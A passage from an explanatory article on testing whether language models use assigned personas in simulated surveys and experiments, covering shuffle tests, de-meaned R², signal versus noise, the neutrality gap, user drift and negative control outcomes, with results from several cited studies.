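| 100, 30, 20 | 60, 70, 20 | 6.7 | 1 |
| 70, 60, 20 | 90, 40, 20 | 13.3 | −1 |

The model that ignores the personas has no deviations to correlate. The models that move 2 points and 20 points in the right direction both get a perfect correlation, although the correct shift is 10 points. The correlation therefore measures whether the model's answers differ between personas in the right direction, but not whether the differences are the right size.

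Ahn and colleagues square this correlation and call the result the de-meaned R². If *z* is person *p*'s answer to question *i*, *ẑ* is the model's prediction and *m*ᵢ is the human item mean, then:

de-meaned R² = [Corr(*z*ₚᵢ − *m*ᵢ, *ẑ*ₚᵢ − *m*ᵢ)]²

The squared correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the model's answers can explain. Squaring removes the sign, so the model in the last row, which mixed up the two residents, would also score 100%. Checking the sign of the correlation first would catch this error.

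A *shuffle test* checks the same thing more directly. The researcher keeps the human answers in place, randomly reassigns the model's answers to other people, and recalculates the score. Shuffling doesn't change the average or spread of the model's answers to each question, so any drop in the score must come from separating the answers from the people they were produced for. Repeating the shuffle thousands of times shows how high a score chance alone can produce.

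The test works best on scores with the item means removed, because ordinary accuracy depends so heavily on the questions that it may hardly fall when answers are paired with the wrong personas. Like a swap test, it also needs personas who would really answer differently.

### Signal and noise in a person's answers

A low score can mean that the model missed something about the person, or that there was little to find. People give different answers to the same question on different days, and no model can predict that variation.

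Ahn and colleagues split each deviation into three parts. Suppose that, in a larger survey with the same item means, resident C answers 90, 60 and 30, which is 10 points above average on every item. The stable part of this general tendency is the *person signal*. A's deviations of +10, −10 and 0 average to zero, so A has no person signal. A differs from other people only in which proposals A prefers, and the stable part of that pattern is the *person-by-item signal*. The remainder is *noise*, which changes when the same person answers the same question again.

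Separating signal from noise requires asking people twice. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of deviations equals the stable share of their variance, *V*:

*r* = (*V*person + *V*person-by-item) / (*V*person + *V*person-by-item + *V*noise)

This is also the highest de-meaned R² any model could reach, since a model that predicted the stable part perfectly still could not predict the noise.

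### Four sets of human answers

Ahn and colleagues applied these tests to four public datasets. In Twin-2K-500, 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions in four waves, and the last wave repeated some earlier questions. The Megastudy ran new studies with people from the same pool and used digital twins based on their earlier survey answers (Peng and colleagues, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025). SocSci210 collects 210 social science experiments, and ANES is an American political survey. For SocSci210, Ahn and colleagues ran the released model themselves. For the other three datasets, they scored predictions that the original researchers had released.

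| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its definition differs between datasets, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The baseline scores higher than the model in every row, which shows that a model could reach these levels of accuracy without using any information about the individual. The baseline isn't a better tool for running surveys, though, because it needs human answers to the same questions that the model is supposed to answer in people's place.

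Two groups of researchers had already reached opposite conclusions about similar digital twins because they used different measures. Toubia and colleagues, who built Twin-2K-500, compared the twins' accuracy with how accurately people reproduce their own earlier answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that comparison, the twins reached 89.0% of human accuracy, below the item-mean baseline's 92.6%. Peng and colleagues instead calculated a correlation across people for each question, which twins can't raise by predicting the question's average answer. The average correlation was only about 0.2.

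### Used, but weakly

The Megastudy includes an ablation of the persona. GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the variation between people with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic details, and 4.44% with the full record of each person's earlier surveys, including personality measures and cognitive tests. Adding more material had a larger effect, but the increase was far from proportional, because demographic details take only a few lines of a prompt and produced about half of the total.

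Ahn and colleagues then ran a shuffle test, reassigning the model's predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times. The score fell from 4.44% to 0.002% on average and never exceeded 0.036%. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the original score, and the model's answers depend on the persona. However, with more than 108,000 pairs of answers, this test would detect even a very small effect.

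To estimate how much a model could explain, Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, which people answered twice, about four weeks apart. The two sets of deviations correlated at 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance was stable and a perfect model could have explained that much. GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.28%, or about 9% of the stable variance. A perfect model is a demanding standard, since even people's own earlier answers contain noise and would explain only about 37% of the variance (0.612 squared). That is still seven times what GPT-4.1-mini explained.

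The scoring also slightly penalizes the model for errors unrelated to the persona. If the model rates every bus proposal 10 points too high for everyone, that error stays in its deviations and lowers the correlation. Subtracting the model's own averages from its answers removes the error and raises the Megastudy score from 4.44% to 5.70%. The higher figure is probably better for someone who wants to know only whether the persona had an effect. Both figures support the conclusion that the model uses the persona, but weakly.

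Most of the signal the model missed was specific to the question. Of the 61.2 points of stable variance in Twin-2K-500, only 6.4 were person signal, which reflects how high each person's answers are in general. The other 54.8 were person-by-item signal, which reflects the particular things each person likes. The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, so most of it is predictable in principle.

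### Missing information or unused information

The persona may not contain what the model would need to predict the person's answers. A record of someone's age, income and personality gives little information about whether they like a particular bus lane. The large differences in results between types of question fit this explanation. On ten questions about people's own support for policies, the model recovered 13.4 points of variance through the person-by-item signal. On 29 questions outside that task, it recovered 0.4, although the signal was nearly as large there.

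But the records contain more information than the language model used. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple linear method, to the records from which the personas came. It explained 9.00% of the variation in the Megastudy and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language model. However, the regression learned from other people's answers how each question relates to age, personality and so on, while the language model had to work this out from the prompt and its general training. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model could have extracted the information without examples. Even the regression left most of the stable variance unexplained, so both explanations are probably partly right.

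GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro did no better in the Megastudy, scoring between 2.19% and 3.44%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help either. All of these models are older than the best current ones, which might use a persona more fully.

Fine-tuning on human answers weakened the match between personas and answers. In the Megastudy, it widened the spread of the model's answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the recovered person-by-item signal fell from 4.31 points to 1.71. In Twin-2K-500, the signal fell from 5.67 points to 0.52. The fine-tuned models' average answers also followed the human averages less closely. More varied answers are therefore not evidence of a better fit to individuals, since a model can produce them by assigning strong opinions to people who don't hold them.

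These two attempts provide little evidence about fine-tuning in general. Peng and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned model followed instructions less well, and Toubia and colleagues trained theirs lightly, on 500 personas. In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of the variation in studies it had trained on but 0.73% in studies it hadn't, where an untuned GPT-4o-mini explained 1.77%. Researchers who test a fine-tuned model on questions it was trained on can easily mistake knowledge of those questions for an ability to use personas.

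### How much a persona should explain

A low score is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how much the persona's traits affect real people's answers. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this for ten tasks in which people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They used regression to predict each rating from the rater's traits, mostly demographics and sometimes attitudes or behaviour, while controlling for differences between the texts. The traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings, whereas similar traits explained about 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

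The percentages for the rating tasks are shares of the total variance, including differences between the texts, so they look smaller than they would on Ahn and colleagues' measure. In one toxicity dataset, traits explained 4.5% of the total variance and the texts about 57%, which means traits explained about 10% of the rest. That is still small, and a model that gave very different toxicity ratings for every persona would overstate how much people's traits affect their ratings.

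Hu and Collier also ran six language models with and without personas on four of the tasks. The personas reduced the average error on the three tasks that used a rating scale. But the variance that the models' answers explained rose by 0.06 and 0.01 on two tasks and fell by 0.01 and 0.02 on the other two. The models were from 2023, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest. On a set of survey questions, personas improved the predictions more when people's traits were more strongly related to their answers, a result that has probably aged better. On these questions, the best model with personas captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the human answers could explain.

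Before running a matching test, a researcher who has human answers can check how well the traits in the personas predict them. If traits explain only 3% of the variance in the answers to a question, a shuffle test on it can show a faint effect at best, and a failure would be hard to interpret. Questions whose answers traits predict well, like the 2012 vote, are a much better test of whether a model can use a persona at all.

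### Recovering the persona from free text

Speeches and posts have no item means to subtract. The researcher can instead train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to guess which persona wrote each text:

1. Have the model write many texts as each persona, and label each text with its persona.
2. Convert each text into numbers that record how often it uses each word or short sequence of letters, with more weight on those that are rare elsewhere.
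3. Train the classifier on most of the texts.
4. Have it guess the persona behind each remaining text, and compare its accuracy with random guessing.

If the personas had no effect on the model's answers, a classifier would match answers to personas no better than chance. Human coders can attempt the same matching without seeing the persona labels.

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) used this method on a simulated social network. The agents' personas came from real accounts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and each agent ran on one of five open-weight models. The researchers rotated the models among the personas, so that the same persona appeared with different models. From 145,090 posts and comments, the classifier picked the right persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, against 2.3% by chance. A similar classifier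 identified which of the five models had written a text 92% of the time.

Those two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because guessing among five models is right 20% of the time. The persona classifier did 14 times better than chance, and the model classifier did less than five times better. In a more direct comparison, Roytburg and Ippolito averaged all the texts for each pairing of model and persona and looked for the most similar other pairing. In 92% of cases, it had the same model and a different persona. This comparison favours the model too, since for each pairing, roughly ten times as many others share its model as share its persona. Still, 92% is far more than that imbalance would produce, so the choice of model strongly affected the wording.

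The 32.6% figure also depends on how much text the classifier is given. It applies to single posts and comments, many of which could have come from anyone. When Roytburg and Ippolito combined all the posts that an agent wrote in one run, a classifier using word frequencies identified the persona 73% of the time. It identified the base model 80% of the time on the same combined texts, a smaller gap than the headline numbers suggest. Personas were also easier to recognise in some models' output than in others. On single texts, classifiers trained separately on each model's output identified the persona 50.8% of the time for Gemma and 22.3% for Qwen.

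### Copying words from the prompt

A classifier may succeed because the model repeats its prompt. In the social network, each agent's prompt contained the account's name, short biography and up to five of its earlier posts. One biography mentions security audits, code optimisation and market trading. If that agent keeps writing about security audits, the classifier will identify it, even if the persona has no effect on what the agent argues or whom it agrees with.

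When Roytburg and Ippolito gave the classifier only measures of writing style, its accuracy on the combined posts fell to 22%. With measures of meaning, it reached 76% to 83%. The personas therefore showed up mainly in what the agents wrote about, and the prompt supplied those topics directly. Each agent also saw a recap of its own recent posts before writing again, so a copied phrase could easily recur. The training and test texts came from the same runs, so the classifier could have learned to recognise a long conversation thread instead of a persona.

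Copying is still a response to the persona, since a different biography would have led to different topics, but it is a shallow one, like the nurse's repeating "5:10" from the transit notice. Roytburg and Ippolito's classifier can't separate copying from deeper effects. A researcher could do so by deleting from the outputs every distinctive word that also appears in the prompt, then running the classifier again. A stronger test would use two biographies that describe the same person in different words. The researcher would train the classifier on texts from one version and test it on texts from the other. At the bus hearing, the researcher could ask the nurse and the other speakers about school meals, a topic for which their personas contain no phrases to reuse.

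Even real differences in wording may have few consequences. Roytburg and Ippolito measured how many comments each agent received per post. In simulations that mixed four models, an agent's base model explained 31.7% of the variation and its persona explained 5.6%. On held-out data, the persona explained none of it. Someone who used these simulations to study which kinds of people attract attention would mostly have been studying which model each agent ran on. A classifier that matches texts to personas would not have revealed this. Any unwanted side effect of a persona would also have counted as a success, because anything that sets a persona's texts apart makes them easier to recognise.

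### Responses that are too strong

A model can exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, as Smith reported for the Pew Research Center, even when its answers vary much less than people's, as Ahn and colleagues found in three of their four datasets. Suppose two groups average 40 and 60 on some question, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. If a model answers 30 for everyone in one group and 70 for everyone in the other, it doubles the gap between the groups. Yet its answers have an overall standard deviation of 20, compared with about 27 for people's answers, because they don't vary within either group.

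Shuffle tests don't catch exaggeration. The model that answered 100, 30 and 20 for resident A and 60, 70 and 20 for B gave answers twice as far from the average as the residents' own. It matched each person's pattern perfectly, so shuffling would make its score much worse. But its average error was 6.7 points, the same as that of the item-mean baseline, which ignores personas, and any further exaggeration would have made it less accurate than the baseline. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a model that scores below the baseline is ignoring its personas or overusing them.

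To distinguish these cases, the researcher can regress people's real deviations on the model's. A slope of 1 means the model's differences between people are the right size on average, and a slope of 0.5 means they are twice as large as they should be. Ahn and colleagues' figures for the Megastudy imply a slope of roughly 0.4, so when the model put two participants 10 points apart, the real gap was only about 4 points on average. The model's answers varied less than people's, but still too much given how little the model got right about each person. This helps explain how the model could use the personas and still do worse than a baseline that didn't use them.

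Shrinking all the differences by the same factor would help in such a case, but it wouldn't fix the group-level errors that Ratto (2026) found in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*. Ratto compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than the item-mean baseline applied to groups, which gives every group the survey's average answer. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and compressed them on others. On specific questions, they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race but erased differences in reported access to services. They also rarely reproduced which groups differed most, an error that no rescaling can correct.

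## Testing that a change of persona alters only what it should

Both the useful and the unwanted effects of a persona can raise a model's score on matching tests, so selectivity needs a separate test. Suppose a researcher edits the persona of the nurse at the bus hearing so that she owns a car. She should become less opposed to losing the 5:10 run, but her choice of colour for the new bus shelters should stay the same. Measuring selectivity therefore requires a *target* question, whose answer the edit should change, and a *non-target* question, whose answer it should leave unchanged. The table shows three possible models.

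| Model | Opposes the cut, no car | Opposes the cut, car | Picks green shelters, no car | Picks green shelters, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona has no effect | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Car changes every answer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Selective | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The test needs both questions, because a model that ignores the persona would get full marks on the shelter question alone, and a model that changes every answer when car ownership changes would get full marks on the bus question alone. The non-target question also has to be unrelated to the edit. Parking charges would be a poor choice, since car owners have good reason to answer differently.

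### The neutrality gap

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both measurements for a set of open-weight models. In one test, the researchers change the persona's attitude to risk. For the target question, the model chooses for the persona between a region with variable sales and one with stable sales, where the expected volume is the same. For the non-target question, it chooses between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one with the same price and fit.

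Each non-target question was run with three versions of the persona. The unspecified version omits colour. The directional version includes a preference, such as a strong liking for muted finishes. The neutral version includes a statement that the user has no consistent preference in colour saturation.

The directional condition is easy to pass, because the model only has to pick the option that matches the stated preference. The neutral condition removes this shortcut. A neutral persona can favor one case, even choosing pewter 90% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether the persona likes risk or avoids it.

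For a non-target question *q* under condition *c*, the *sensitivity* is the total variation distance between the model's answers for the two attitudes to risk:

S(*c*, *q*) = TV(π(· | high risk, *c*, *q*), π(· | low risk, *c*, *q*))

Here π is the model's probability distribution over the two options, so S is the change in the probability of choosing tangerine. Ren and colleagues calculated S separately for each order and labelling of the options and then averaged the results, so that opposite shifts couldn't cancel out. They counted a sensitivity above 0.15 as a shift. To pass, a model had to shift in at most 5% of cases and keep the persona's effect on the target questions at 90% or more of its size in the unspecified condition.

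Ren and colleagues used 477 cases, which they call held-out worlds, in their main test. Depending on the model, 0% to 3.6% of the worlds shifted with a stated preference, and 37.7% to 76.3% shifted with stated neutrality. They call this difference the *neutrality gap*. Every model would have failed at any threshold below 0.95, so the choice of threshold hardly matters.

The test was narrower than the number 477 suggests, because the worlds reuse 40 questions, 39 of which had also appeared in the set used to choose the prompts. When Ren and colleagues treated the question as the unit of analysis, the uncertainty grew, but even the best model's failure rate had a 95% interval of 25% to 52%. For four of the five models, the prompt also included a statement that the persona was directly relevant, which might have encouraged the spillover. But without any added instruction, 45% to 72% of worlds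 still shifted under neutrality.

A second test used 200 newly written items, 160 of them non-target. It added two pairs of attributes and replaced one model. Some personas differed in attitude to risk, and others in whether they would take a smaller reward now or wait for a larger one. The last four columns show how many of the 40 items of each kind shifted under neutrality.

| Model | Unspecified | Preference stated | Neutral | Vivid or muted | Red or blue | Audible or quiet | Horizontal or vertical |
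|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 0% | 51% | 40 | 3 | 31 | 8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 76% | 0.3% | 58% | 40 | 0 | 12 | 40 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 79% | 0% | 81% | 40 | 39 | 13 | 38 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 93% | 0% | 79% | 40 | 18 | 35 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 0% | 67% | 40 | 33 | 30 | 4 |

Declaring neutrality didn't lower the share of shifting items in Gemma-2 or Qwen3.5-9B. The size of the gap depends heavily on the attributes. Every model failed every item about vivid and muted colours, while attitude to risk changed the choice between red and blue on none of the 40 items for OLMo-2 and on 39 for Gemma-2.

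Among the held-out worlds that shifted in both the neutral and unspecified conditions, the shifts also went in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 comparisons. The neutral sentence seems to leave the model's existing association between risk and colour in place.

Under neutrality, the target effect stayed almost exactly the same size, so the models were still using the risk description. Stating a preference sometimes weakened the target effect, which measuring only the phone cases would not have shown. When the preference was in the negative direction (for colour, a liking for muted finishes), the effect fell to 82% of its original size for Qwen3-32B on the held-out worlds and to 77% for OLMo-2 on the new items.

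The neutral condition included only open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, so the gap may be smaller in the best current models. Ren and colleagues tested eight larger models through hosted services, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but measured the spillover from a risk-seeking persona without a declaration of neutrality. The persona moved these models' everyday style choices towards the more striking option by 10 to 80 percentage points.

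### Brochure colours and investment choices

Ren and colleagues tested whether a seemingly harmless shift, such as in the colour of a phone case, could distort a result that a researcher cares about. They had five open-weight models choose between two investment funds, one more volatile than the other, in 60 scenarios. The persona had no colour preference, and the prompt explained that the brochure colours were random. They were interested in how much more often the risk-seeking persona chose the volatile fund than the cautious persona did.

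The estimated average effect was 95.0 percentage points when the volatile fund had a vivid brochure and the stable fund had a muted one. Swapping the colours, which should have been irrelevant, lowered the estimate by 25.5 points to 69.5.

The gap behind that average varied widely between models. It was 53.6 points for OLMo-2, 49.9 for Qwen3 and 25.6 for Gemma-2, but only 1.6 for Qwen2.5 and −3.2 for Mistral. The usual remedy is to run both pairings and average the results. This cancels the effect of the colours on the comparison, but the labels still weakened the effect the experiment was meant to measure. In four of the five models, the averaged effect was less than 90% of the effect without colours.

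### Why declaring neutrality doesn't work

The models registered the neutral sentence, but their choices often shifted anyway. Ren and colleagues showed each model the same persona and options and asked in separate runs what preference the persona stated and which option the user would choose. In 515 of 800 comparisons on the new items, the model reported the neutral preference with at least 90% accuracy while its choices shifted by more than 0.15. In the investment test, Qwen3 and Gemma-2 reported neutrality at least 97% of the time and still had large gaps.

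To find where the influence enters, the researchers blocked parts of the models' attention. When they stopped the risk description from affecting the neutral sentence as the model read the persona, the shift shrank in only one of five models. When they instead stopped the model from drawing directly on the risk description as it compared the options, the shift shrank by 72% to 88%, and the average sensitivity fell from 0.328 to 0.065.

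The model relies on the same route to answer the target questions, so blocking it completely reduced the target effect to 3% of its original size. Blocking only the most influential 20% of *attention heads*, the parallel units that carry out attention, lowered the average sensitivity to 0.096 but left only 52% of the target effect. Blocking 5% preserved 90% of the target effect, but most of the shift also remained, with an average sensitivity of 0.226. No setting gave both low spillover and a strong target effect in all five models.

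A stated colour preference works differently, by outweighing the risk description, which the model could still draw on. When Ren and colleagues replaced the stored content of the neutral sentence with that of a directional one, sensitivity fell to 0.018 and 98% of the target effect remained. Stating a preference doesn't help a researcher who wants to simulate someone without one.

Instructions show a similar pattern. Ren and colleagues tried several on GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, using 18 combinations of model, task and persona in which a risk-seeking or frugal persona had clearly spilled over into unrelated choices. Telling the model not to let the trait affect those choices contained the spillover in 5 combinations, while telling it to use ordinary, understated preferences for them contained it in 14. The second instruction is sensible for many simulations, but it gives every persona the same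 understated preferences outside the assigned trait.

### Treatments that change the simulated user

Spillover can also occur when the persona stays fixed and the researcher changes something the simulated person sees, such as a price, a message or a chatbot's behaviour. Gui and Toubia (2023) made this argument early on in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They told GPT-4o-mini the current price of a grocery product and asked it to fill in other details. When they raised that price, the model also gave higher values for the number of days until the product expired, the price the customer had paid last time and the price of a competing product.

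Those guesses are reasonable because expensive products usually have expensive rivals, but an experiment on price should change only the price. Gui and Toubia compared simulated purchases of 40 products with a survey of about 1,000 people. The survey respondents bought less as prices rose, while the model's purchases first rose with price and then fell.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) generalize this as *user drift* in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may respond as a serious athlete would if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and as someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. Both conversations start from the same persona, but by the time the researcher asks how helpful the coach was, the model may be simulating a different person in each.

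In an experiment on real people, random assignment prevents this. A person's traits exist before the treatment, and chance decides who gets which version, so both groups contain the same mix of people. Let *L* be the traits stated in the persona, *x* the unstated ones, *a* the treatment and *Y* the response. The average response in a randomised experiment is:

E[*Y*(*a*) | *L*] = Σₓ E[*Y* | *a*, *x*, *L*] · P(*x* | *L*)

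A language model fills in the unstated traits after it has seen the treatment, so the simulated average is instead:

E[*Y* | *a*, *L*] = Σₓ E[*Y* | *a*, *x*, *L*] · P(*x* | *a*, *L*)

The only difference is that the mix of unstated traits now depends on *a*. Lin and colleagues call the part of the observed effect that comes from this change "selection bias". Subtracting it from the observed effect gives the randomised effect.

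Suppose the transit office tests a technical letter and a friendly letter about the bus cuts. Among drivers, 80% accept the cuts after the technical letter and 70% after the friendly one. Among bus riders, the figures are 40% and 30%, so the technical letter raises acceptance by 10 points in both groups. But suppose the persona doesn't say whether the resident drives, and the model plays a driver in 70% of runs with the technical letter and 30% with the friendly one. Overall acceptance is then 68% with the technical letter and 42% with the friendly one, a difference of 26 points. Of these, 16 arise because the model plays a driver more often with the technical letter.

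### Negative control outcomes

The researcher can't see all the traits that a model has filled in, but can ask about some of them. A *negative control outcome* is an answer that the treatment could not change in a real experiment, such as the person's race. If simulated residents report a different race when they receive a different letter, the letter has changed which people the model is simulating.

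Lin and colleagues set two requirements for a good negative control. The treatment must have no causal effect on it, and it must be informative about the unstated traits that might drift. They measure drift as the total variation distance between the control answers under the two treatments, and try to reduce it as follows:

1. Run each persona many times under both treatments.
2. In separate branches of each conversation, ask the outcome question and the control questions, so that no answer influences another.
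3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of control answers for each persona, and average over personas.
4. If the average exceeds a chosen limit, ask each simulated user about further traits under both treatments.
5. For each persona, draw one set of those answers at random from the pooled runs of both treatments, and add it to the persona.
6. Start again with the longer persona and no memory of the earlier conversations. Stop when the distance falls below the limit or the budget runs out.

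Pooling the answers in step 5 prevents either treatment from determining the revised persona. If the researcher adds "drives to work" to a resident's persona, that resident drives to work whichever letter they receive.

They tested the procedure on six models in three settings. In the first, simulated survey respondents read one of two statements about immigration and then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority. In the other two, a simulated user discussed a book or a film with a recommendation agent instructed to be positive or negative about it, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. Each persona began with only an age and a sex. Most models ran 100 personas 30 times under each treatment, while Gemini 3 Flash ran 10 personas five times.

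The controls included citizenship, race, political party and ideology. In the survey, every model's answers to the controls differed between the two statements before any adjustment, and the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, drifted most. Drift varied more in the conversations. In the film conversations, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B hardly drifted, which may not be a good sign, since they were the worst at recalling their own personas in the book conversations.

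Lin and colleagues then added up to 26 traits, two at a time. In the survey, drift fell over the rounds, but in several models it first rose as they added region, income, education and marital status. It fell once they added religion, and again with traits tied to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. This is a concern for the many simulations whose personas contain only demographic details. In the conversations, adjustment worked well for some models, such as Gemma-4-31B, but had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

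The estimated treatment effects changed over the early rounds and then levelled off, as expected if drift had been distorting them. But Lin and colleagues had no matching experiment on people to compare them with, so the estimates could have levelled off at a wrong value.

Adding traits or other details can also make a simulation less accurate. When Gui and Toubia stated a competitor's price to stop the model from guessing it, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers are less attentive to prices. As Gui and Toubia expanded the personas from 14 traits to 30, the error relative to human choices fell and then rose. The added traits also usually have definite values, as in Ren and colleagues' directional condition. The neutrality gap suggests that adding a neutral trait, such as "has no strong views on immigration", would work less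 well.

In a 2025 revision of their paper, Gui and Toubia propose telling the model about the experiment instead. Their prompt explains that the price is random and that the customer sees only one price. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the average error in purchase probability from 0.532 to 0.397, and it helped every model they tested. The new prompt also asks the model to predict a customer's behaviour as an expert, rather than to be the customer as the old one did, so the explanation of the experiment may not account for all of the improvement. An error of 0.397 is still very large, and fine-tuning on the human survey reduced the error far more, to 0.134 with the old prompt and 0.113 with the new one.

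### Badly chosen controls

A negative control can miss drift. If the technical letter turns residents into drivers but doesn't change their race, a question about race will show no difference even though the estimate is off by 16 points. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this with books, where for some models the demographic controls barely changed while the estimated effect kept changing. At the bus hearing, a better control would be to ask whether the resident owned a car before the letter arrived.

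The opposite mistake is to choose a control that the treatment can change. One of Lin and colleagues' survey controls asks how much priority the government should give to terrorism. But one of the two statements that respondents read first cites national security concerns, and a real person might well rate terrorism higher after reading it, so a shift in that answer is weak evidence of drift. The control on whether the user had heard of the book before has a milder form of this problem, because people may be more willing to claim they know a book that someone has just praised.

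Refusals can also hide drift. Lin and colleagues recorded answers outside the listed options as "unknown", and GPT-OSS-20B often refused to answer. If 90% of runs end in a refusal under both treatments, the distance can't exceed 0.10, even if every remaining answer changes.

Small samples have the reverse effect, because they raise the noise floor. For an evenly split yes-or-no trait, the floor is about 0.10 with 30 answers per treatment and about 0.25 with five. A more detailed persona tends to make a model's answers more uniform, which lowers the floor, so part of the decline over the adjustment rounds may come from the lower floor rather than from less drift.

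The added traits can also be too closely related to the control questions. If the persona includes an answer about party loyalty, the model can easily infer the person's party under either treatment. Its answer to a control question about party then stops changing between treatments, although traits that nobody asked about may still change. A researcher can guard against this by reserving some control questions that have little to do with any of the added traits.

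### Whether correlated traits make spillover realistic

An obvious objection is that a perfectly selective model would be less realistic, because real traits are correlated. People who enjoy risk may also like bright colours, and a model that has learned this association would simulate them more accurately by choosing the tangerine case.

The objection holds against any design that swaps one persona for another, leaves the non-target trait unspecified and counts every shift as an error. If the researcher replaces the nurse with a retired accountant, opinions on school meals may change for good reasons. Ren and colleagues accept this and don't treat shifts in the unspecified condition as violations of an instruction. They also left food and travel out of their headline results because people who seek stimulation may differ on both.

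Even there, the objection accounts only for a shift of a realistic size. Suppose that liking risk and liking vivid colours both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.3, a fairly strong link for such different traits. People with an above-median liking for risk would be about 19 percentage points more likely than everyone else to have an above-median liking for vivid colours. Ren and colleagues' personas describe consistent risk-takers, so a somewhat larger difference would be reasonable. But on the 20 colour questions from their main test, attitude to risk moved Qwen3-32B's choices by 91 points. It is also hard to think of a human correlation that would explain why patience affects a preference for horizontal or vertical layouts.

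Models can also link traits that are uncorrelated in the examples they are given. In another experiment, Ren and colleagues put 16 examples of users in the prompt. The models' choices generally followed the direction of the correlation when the two traits were strongly correlated in the examples, but the target trait still moved the non-target choice by 20 to 35 points when they were uncorrelated.

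Stating that the user has no colour preference answers more of the objection. If risk-takers choose tangerine because they tend to like vivid colours, the link should disappear for a risk-taker who has no colour preference. Risk-takers might still break ties differently, perhaps by picking the brighter case for fun. Ren and colleagues tested something close to this on two models by adding a rule that the user takes whichever option comes first when two options differ only in the non-target trait. The shifts shrank, but they still exceeded the threshold on between 6 and 18 of the 20 questions for each pair of traits. A correlation between traits can't justify these remaining shifts, because the prompt already included a rule for breaking ties.

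The objection does not hold for a well-chosen negative control in a simulated experiment. Bus riders and drivers may differ in many ways, but a letter from the transit office can't change whether a resident rode the bus or drove before opening it. The correlation explains why the model predicts that someone who receives a technical letter drives, but when letters are randomly assigned, the type of letter should not predict how a resident traveled before it arrived.

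The right test for a persona swap depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone comparing nurses with accountants as they really are should let the other traits vary, and needs human data to check whether they vary by the right amount. Ren and colleagues had no such data, so they couldn't tell how much spillover would be realistic. Someone who wants the effect of car ownership alone has to hold the other traits fixed, because even realistic spillover would bias the estimate.

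## Asking the model what it was told and what it used

Swap tests and shuffle tests need many runs, whereas asking the model takes one more message. After the nurse has spoken at the bus hearing, a researcher can ask a *recall question*, such as which bus the notice cancels. The researcher can also ask for a *self-description*, such as how much the nurse worries about getting home, or a *source report* on whether the speech drew on the notice or on what the model already knew. These requests test different abilities, and a model may correctly name the cancelled bus but still have written a speech that would suit anyone.

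### Manipulation checks

Psychologists have long asked people similar questions. In an experiment, a manipulation is what the researcher changes for one group, and a *manipulation check* tests whether the change had the intended effect. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, participants read about an animal's fate and rated its mental abilities. The researchers then asked them whether the animal had gone to other paddocks, been set free in a forest or become meat. Nine participants failed at least one check.

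Such a check shows whether people read and understood the story, but not whether it changed how they felt. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* raises this problem for studies that ask people to remember a relevant event, because someone can accurately recall having felt powerless without feeling powerless now.

A check can also alter what it is supposed to measure. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, warn that it may prompt thoughts that would not otherwise have occurred, and so amplify or undo the manipulation. With a language model, the researcher can easily avoid this by copying the conversation, asking the question in the copy and continuing the original without it.

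Copying is a bigger problem with models than with people. A human participant has to remember the story, but a model usually still has the brief in its prompt and can pass the check by repeating it. Ren and colleagues found that models could accurately report a persona's neutral colour preference while their colour choices kept shifting.

### Stable self-reports and fading behaviour

*Stable Personas* compares what models report about themselves with how they come across to others. The researchers gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. They wrote three versions of each persona: a description using words such as "frequently" or "sometimes", a set of ratings out of seven, and a paraphrase of the description.

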